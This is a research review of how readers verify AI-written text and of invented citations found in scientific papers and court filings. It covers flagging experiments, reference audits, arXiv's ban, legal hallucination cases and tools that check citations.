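In an earlier study for the same project, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed doubtful in AI-written texts. They often doubted exact dates, numbers, names and titles, and found such details easy to look up. A simple flagger would often mark what these readers already doubted, which would reduce its benefit. But 13 of the 18 people who used U-Lens said it drew their attention to details they would normally have accepted, such as a birthplace.

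### What happens to unmarked text

Readers may assume that an unmarked statement is safe to believe. Pennycook and colleagues named this the "implied truth effect" in 2020, after experiments with news headlines. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked ones.

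Flags could have the same effect. A reader of the hospital paragraph might see no flag on the pharmacist's name and wrongly conclude that somebody had confirmed it.

The experiments with AI-written text give mixed evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that 87 percent of the unmarked tokens survived unchanged in code with edit marks, compared with 79 percent of all tokens in code without marks. This looks like neglect of the unmarked code, but the comparison is uneven, because the edit marks had already taken out the tokens that most needed changing. The published averages imply that about 23 percent of the tokens carried an edit mark. When programmers saw the code without any marks, those tokens survived 53.5 percent of the time, so the others must have survived at a rate of about:

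(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) ÷ 0.77 = 87%

That is the same as the rate with edit marks, so by this rough calculation, the marks didn't make programmers neglect the rest of the code.

The results with random hedges don't show the effect either. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the group with personal hedges were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who never saw a hedge. Hedging some answers seems to have made people more cautious about the others too. In the group with impersonal hedges, the figure was also 33 percent. Kim and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

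In interviews, six of the 18 U-Lens users worried that the tool broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if U-Lens left a sentence unmarked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text, so it's unclear which reaction has the larger effect on how many errors readers catch.

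The heat map's effect on agreement is also consistent with implied truth, since most words in an answer are pale. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level scores can reassure people.

Marks can also make the text they cover more believable. *Highlighted Chain of Thought* (2025) had models highlight the facts from the question that they used in their answers. The highlights helped people recognise right answers, but also tended to make them believe wrong ones. A tool should therefore make it obvious whether its marks mean that an answer has support, as these highlights suggest, or that the reader should check it, as a flag does.

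An orange or red flag could make readers think a sound citation is false. One of the six people Do and Geyer (2025) interviewed while designing the displays for *Hide or Highlight* said that orange "generally indicates that something is wrong". A neutral label such as "not yet checked" would be closer to what a flag means, although none of these experiments tested one.

### Ignored marks

People who see too many warnings can stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. One programmer in the code experiment recalled that the probability display marked every second or third line, and ignored all the marks as noise. Both methods marked almost the same number of characters, but the edit marks were concentrated in the task with the most mistakes, while the probability marks were spread over all three tasks. Another programmer complained that the probability marks fell on code the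 model had got right. The number of marks may therefore matter less than how often they are worth following.

Some users of the medical heat map found that it guided their attention, while others called it visual noise. Several people in the U-Lens experiment said that the sentence labels drew attention to too many sentences, so they still had to decide where to start.

*Highlight All the Phrases*, by Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), gives a further hint that the number of marks matters. In the study, 208 IBM employees, 104 in each of two experiments, saw answers with colours or scores that showed how well each part matched a source. They rated each design but didn't have to find any errors. People rated answers with every term coloured as easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, where the answer had 10 marked terms, but harder in the second, where the answers had 17 or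 39. The topics and the way of scoring also changed between the experiments, so the number of marks may not be the whole explanation.

None of these studies varied only the number of marks, so they don't show how many a reader will tolerate. They do cast doubt on whether a tool should mark every verifiable claim. The average Copilot answer contained about 32 such claims by Claimify's count, which is close to the 39 marked terms that people found hard to use.

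### Helping a reader finish a check

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of giving readers evidence for checking a claim. They had a model extract details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about animal conservation. They then replaced some of the correct details with plausible false ones, so that 30 percent of the answers people saw were wrong. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers.

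One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw a language model's explanation. The times in the table cover only correct judgements.

| Help | Time per answer | Right verdicts | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 65% | 81% |
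| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 87% | 40% |

The figures for errors caught are approximate and follow from the averages for verdicts and acceptance:

share of errors caught = ½ × (1 − (share accepted − share of right verdicts) ÷ 0.3)

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many errors they caught. People who read an explanation accepted almost everything, so they were right about nearly all of the correct answers (70 percent of the total) but missed most of the errors. The group with passages caught about twice as many errors, but it also rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers, compared with 9 percent for the group with whole articles.

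Irons and colleagues' experiment put the explanations at an unfair disadvantage. They prompted the model to justify every answer, even the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes pointed out an error anyway. Explanations written to identify mistakes might help readers more, and U-Lens users valued explanations of what could be wrong with a claim. A tool shouldn't ask a model to defend its own answer and then present the result as a check.

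The best form of help also depends on the claim. For simple details, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with an explanation, and slightly but not significantly more accurate than those with passages. A flag on a number could therefore open the passage that should contain it, while a flag on an interpretation should open the full document.

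These results give more realistic values for the errors-removed formula. The invented example with 40 claims assumed that readers act on 60 percent of the marks and that 90 percent of their checks succeed. In the car experiment, 48 percent of the people who began with a full comparison asked a useful follow-up question when the colours pointed to errors. In the U-Lens experiment, 72.5 percent of checks ended in the right verdict. With those values, the flags remove 4 × 0.75 × 0.48 × 0.725 = 1.04 of the four errors, instead of 1.62. If readers also had the relevant passages and caught 81 percent of the errors they checked, the flags would remove 1.17.

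The two values come from different tasks, so the result is only a rough guide. The participants also knew they were in a study and had to judge the answers. People reading a chatbot's reply at work or at home may check much less.

### What readers trust and prefer

The displays that people like are often not the ones that make them more accurate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, personal hedges improved accuracy the most but lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on willingness. In the car experiment, colours doubled accuracy on the hard task without significantly changing how people rated the tool's reliability or the experience of using it.

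Do and colleagues studied only people's ratings. In both experiments, people preferred the design that coloured every phrase by how well it matched the source. Most of the designs also raised trust. In the first experiment, trust in the system rose from 2.6 out of 7 with plain text to 3.3 with every phrase coloured, although both versions had the same wording and about half of the answer was wrong.

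A small group had believed the plain answer was mostly accurate, and their trust fell once they saw the colours. This suggests that colours based on good information can move trust in the right direction. The researchers created the scores by hand or by comparing the text with a correct version, so the colours were much more reliable than a model's confidence would be. In the first experiment, people also rated the preferred design as easier to check than plain text, but there was no significant difference in the second.

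A tool could also remove weak statements or make them vaguer instead of marking them. Do and Geyer compared this approach with highlighting in an experiment where 148 people read an AI's answer and then answered questions. One version replaced false details with an ellipsis in brackets. Another made them vaguer, for example by changing a move to Paris in 1950 to a move to another country in the 1950s. Both versions raised trust more than highlighting did, and people thought the answers were just as good.

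These versions relied on people to judge which facts were false, and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand. A tool that relied on model confidence would also remove many true statements, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, and leave in any false statements the model was confident about. Readers would then have fewer statements to check and would trust the remaining ones more.

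### A trial of flags against confidence

None of these experiments compared check-worthiness flags with confidence scores on the same texts. Mei and colleagues come nearest, but both of their displays used the model's own signals. A direct trial would randomly assign readers to one of five versions of the same answers:

- **No marks.** This group shows how many errors people find unaided.
- **Random marks.** Random hedges made people more accurate, so a trial needs to separate the effect of being told to check from the effect of marking the right claims.
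- **Flags.** A flagger marks citations, figures, causal claims and other statements that matter to the reader's task.
- **Low confidence.** The marks fall on the claims with the lowest confidence, using the best signal available for the model.
- **Both.** The tool estimates the chance of error from the type of claim and the confidence score together.

Every marked version should have the same number of marks, as in the code experiment, and the same label, such as "check this", so that the versions differ only in which claims are marked. A later trial could compare this label with a visible confidence score.

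The answers should come from a current model and contain the errors it makes naturally. Planted errors might favour one kind of warning, and if half the content is wrong, any increase in suspicion improves readers' results. Fact-checkers would need to verify every claim beforehand, including the unmarked ones. Readers would have limited time, the same search tools, and a decision to make based on the answer, such as which treatment programme a hospital should fund.

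The main result would be the number of errors readers correct, weighted by how much harm each could do. The researchers should also record how many true claims readers reject and how long they take. To test for implied truth, they should take the claims a display leaves unmarked and compare how often readers catch errors in them with and without the display. Questions about trust and preference could come at the end, with their results reported separately.

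A trial of this kind would be feasible. Suppose each reader receives four texts, each with 40 claims and two errors, and readers correct 30 percent of the errors with one kind of mark and 40 percent with another. If every error were an independent test, each group would need about 350 errors for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But results from the same reader tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.2, which Villavicencio and colleagues used to plan their experiment, each group would need about 106 readers. Five groups would need about 530 readers, not many more than the 404 in the experiment on hedges.

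## Court filings, published papers and tools in use

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to check what a model writes, and the errors they miss can end up in scientific papers and court filings. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from citations.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for invented references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers researchers post before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds articles from biomedical journals.

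The search had three steps:

1. A program took the title from each reference and looked for it in two large databases of academic work. It found 95.1 percent of them.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, and the program searched again with cleaner titles. This left 1.54 percent unmatched.
3. The program looked for the rest on Google Scholar. It accepted a title if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed that several papers had cited the same title.

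An unmatched reference can still be real, since a search may misread a title or miss an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any single reference as invented. They measured how many references went unmatched before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the rate was fairly stable, and treated only the later increase as hallucination. In simplified form:

invented references = unmatched references − (all references × unmatched rate before ChatGPT)

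If 1 percent of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4 percent do now, a batch of 100,000 contains about 400 invented ones, but nobody can tell which of the 1,400 unmatched references are invented.

| Collection | References examined | Share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
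| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million, from a tenth of recent papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The method assumes that ordinary errors have not become more common since 2022. If researchers had started citing more works that databases don't cover, the result would look like hallucination. But the rates were higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of these signs, so language models are probably the main cause.

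The rates are far below the 14 to 95 percent that models produced in laboratory tests. Most references in these papers probably didn't come from a model, and authors must have removed some invented ones before submitting. Nobody knows how many they removed, so the audit can't show how often authors check.

Few papers were full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10 percent of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore unreliable. If one of a paper's 30 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss it five times out of six.

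When the invented references named real researchers as authors, those researchers had published 69 percent more than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. A well-known author is therefore a poor reason to skip checking a reference.

### What moderators and journals missed

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, with help from screening software. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references passed moderation and appeared on the site. The moderators weren't trying to check every reference, and they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults.

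Peer review removed few of the rest. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it may understate how much reviewers catch. Rates of invented references were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

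Few claims are easier to check than whether a paper exists. At its average speed, CiteCheck would take less than five minutes to look up the 30 references in an average arXiv paper. Authors, moderators, editors and reviewers could all have checked, but tens of thousands of invented references still got past them.

Low error rates may be part of the reason. At arXiv's rate of 0.39 percent, a person would have to check about 256 references to find one that a model had invented. Automatic lookup also raises many false alarms. The first search in the audit failed to find 4.9 percent of references, so if 0.39 percent were invented, at most 8 percent of its warnings would have been right.

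Lookups may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem not to exist but are cited in other papers. Their own third step would accept an invented title if enough papers had copied it, and a search tool that uses the same test will present that title to readers as real.

The audit's data end in August 2025, but a later study found that the problem was still growing. The Columbia University study, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, examined 126 million references in PubMed Central. According to The Next Web, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the increase in papers with a few unmatched references amounts to a much higher rate, about one paper in 70. The Columbia team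 may have counted only references that it could individually identify as fabricated, which would explain much of the gap.

### Conference papers and arXiv's ban

Some researchers who build language models also cite works that appear not to exist. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three leading language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program flagged references whose titles had no close match in a database, and the researchers then searched for each flagged reference by hand. About 300 papers, or 1.7 percent, had at least one reference that the researchers couldn't trace to a real work.

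*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) applied a stricter test to research on computing education. Manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated, a precision of 6.5 percent. At SIGCSE TS, one of the conferences in the study, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but none of the right authors. A tool that compares only titles, as Zhao and colleagues' program did, would have passed it.

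In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in a post quoted by FlowingData (2026) that authors take full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they produced them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier that such evidence includes citations to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. After the ban, some authors must get their work through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it. This requirement typically applies to three submissions.

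The ban increases the penalty for an invented citation, so authors have more reason to do a quick check. It gives them less reason to check whether a real paper supports their claim, because that kind of error can rarely be proved beyond dispute. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

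### Hallucinations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

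The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered. Part of the fall may come from a delay in finding cases. Going by the current totals, roughly 1,630 of the decisions date from before mid-May, but the database held only 1,455 then, so Charlotin must have added about 170 later. The counts for the newest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

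On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York law firm with strict rules about AI, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, one of the firm's partners, wrote to the judge to apologise and admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

The firm had already told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". They had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the office manual required them to check every answer and citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion didn't follow these rules. The firm's separate review of legal citations also missed the errors, which opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner then found.

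Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including wrong page references, wrong volume numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. Some of the mistakes were human, and the firm's letter doesn't separate these from the AI's errors in the motion. A program that checked only whether each case existed would have missed many of the mistakes.

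The firm's manual flagged every citation, so the share flagged in the errors-removed formula was 100 percent, but the lawyers skipped the first check and the second one failed. Better flags would not have raised that share, but they might have helped the second reviewer, for example by marking every quotation so that a program could search for it in the cited case.

Even when opponents point out the exact error, the correction can fail:

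- In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fake citations notorious, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned them, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated those as well, according to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*.
- In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute in Delaware, defendants complained of invented quotations. The other side's lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, as Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts.
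- Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them, Masnick reported on the site Techdirt in June 2026.
- A New York lawyer filed false citations on three separate occasions. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

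In *Mata*, the lawyers relied on the model that had made the error to check it. In *Leiske*, the lawyer changed the part that was easiest to prove wrong and left the claim itself unchanged. A flag should therefore direct the reader to the original source and list what to look for there.

### Rules that flag every citation

Courts have begun to require the checks that these lawyers skipped. Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require that filings include verification that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The bankruptcy court in the Prince case has a local rule on the accuracy of filings, which Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledges in its letter.

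A rule like Florida's in effect flags every citation, regardless of the model's confidence or the program used. Its lift among citations is therefore 1, but a lawyer can feasibly look up all of them. The rule also covers specialised tools, which lawyers might otherwise trust too much. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. However, filers in the recorded cases most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

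Under this wording, a lawyer could cite a real case, with the right volume and page, for a point the judge never made, and still argue that the authority exists and the citation is accurate.

A rule can also assign responsibility without changing what people do. Sullivan & Cromwell's policy was at least as demanding as Florida's rule, and it failed. Measuring a rule's effect would require comparing error rates in random samples of filings from before and after it took effect, or from courts with and without one. Counts of sanctions are not a reliable measure, because a new rule may lead judges and opponents to check filings more closely.

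### Tools that check citations

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a citation checker on its legal database, CourtListener. A user pastes a citation into a free web page, which opens the matching case. The page handles one citation at a time, but developers can send a whole brief through a separate service, launched in 2024. That service compares each citation with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. Hicks, writing for the organisation in November 2026, says the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

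The service checks only whether the cited case exists, and flags citations it can't match. It gives no score and doesn't use the model's confidence. A typing error or a gap in the database can also prevent a match.

Other mistakes need different checks. Hicks recommends reading the cited case carefully to check whether it supports the point, and using a citator to check whether a later court has overturned it. A citator is a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Commercial citators have existed for decades, and the Free Law Project is building a free one. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a weak argument.

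Charlotin has also developed PelAIkan, a checker based on the database of cases. Charlotin describes it as an automated reference checker that also detects hallucinations, and offers demonstrations on request.

Some academic search tools check citations before the reader sees the answer. Tay, a data specialist at Singapore Management University's library, says that Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve real papers and verify every citation with ordinary code instead of the language model. Tay tested 100 references and found that such tools almost never invent one. The remaining errors are wrong details copied from the underlying index and real papers that don't support the claim.

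| Tool | What triggers a warning or correction | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtListener's citation service | No match among 18 million citations | Verifies that a case exists and flags the rest | Real cases that don't support the point, or that courts have overturned |
| Academic search tools | Every citation, before display | Verify with code, so readers see few invented works | Real papers that don't support the claim |
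| arXiv's screening | Signs of unchecked AI text, including invented references | Identifies suspect papers | Errors that are open to dispute |

Busy readers don't have to look up each work when they use the academic tools, but a tidy list of real references could make them less likely to check whether the works support the claims.

None of these accounts includes data on how often users open a flagged source, correct the text or ignore the warning. In experiments, some readers learned to ignore marks that often fell on correct text, and lawyers or editors might do the same with a citation checker whose precision is 6 or 8 percent. Makers could record how often users follow a warning and how often they then change the text. They should also plant known errors to find out how many the tool misses, which they rarely report.

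### Errors that nobody records

Charlotin's database includes only cases in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few cases of alleged AI use that Charlotin chose to add. An opponent or a judge must first notice the error, and the judge must mention it in a decision. The total is therefore a poor guide to the share of all filings that contain hallucinations.

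Two British counts show how much the total depends on what is counted. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The second count covers a single year and a smaller area, and it excludes cases that ended without a published judgment. It also includes undisclosed AI use, such as a police officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement meant to make a judge cry.

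Errors that are easy to prove are more likely to enter these records. Suppose 100 briefs cite a case that doesn't exist and another 100 misdescribe a real one. If opponents catch 60 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second, the record will contain 60 invented cases and 10 misdescribed ones, so invented cases will look six times as common even though the two errors were equally frequent.

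Invented citations are the most commonly recorded type of error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). This bias may explain part of that lead. Zhao and colleagues believe that in science, real citations attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, and the newsroom test found mainly errors of interpretation and attribution. Hicks describes research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught these errors.

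The same bias makes the fall in court cases during 2026 hard to interpret. Models may be making fewer errors overall, or they may be inventing fewer cases while misdescribing as many real ones as before. The database doesn't show which is true, because opponents are less likely to catch a misdescribed case than an invented one.

In their audit of references, Zhao and colleagues checked references whether or not anyone had complained, so they can give a rate as well as a count, but only for invented titles. A comparable audit of legal filings would measure the rates of both invented and misdescribed cases by taking a random sample, looking up every authority and having lawyers read each cited passage. If the lawyers also checked the factual claims that had no citation, the audit would show whether readers find more errors by checking flagged citations than by checking claims at random.
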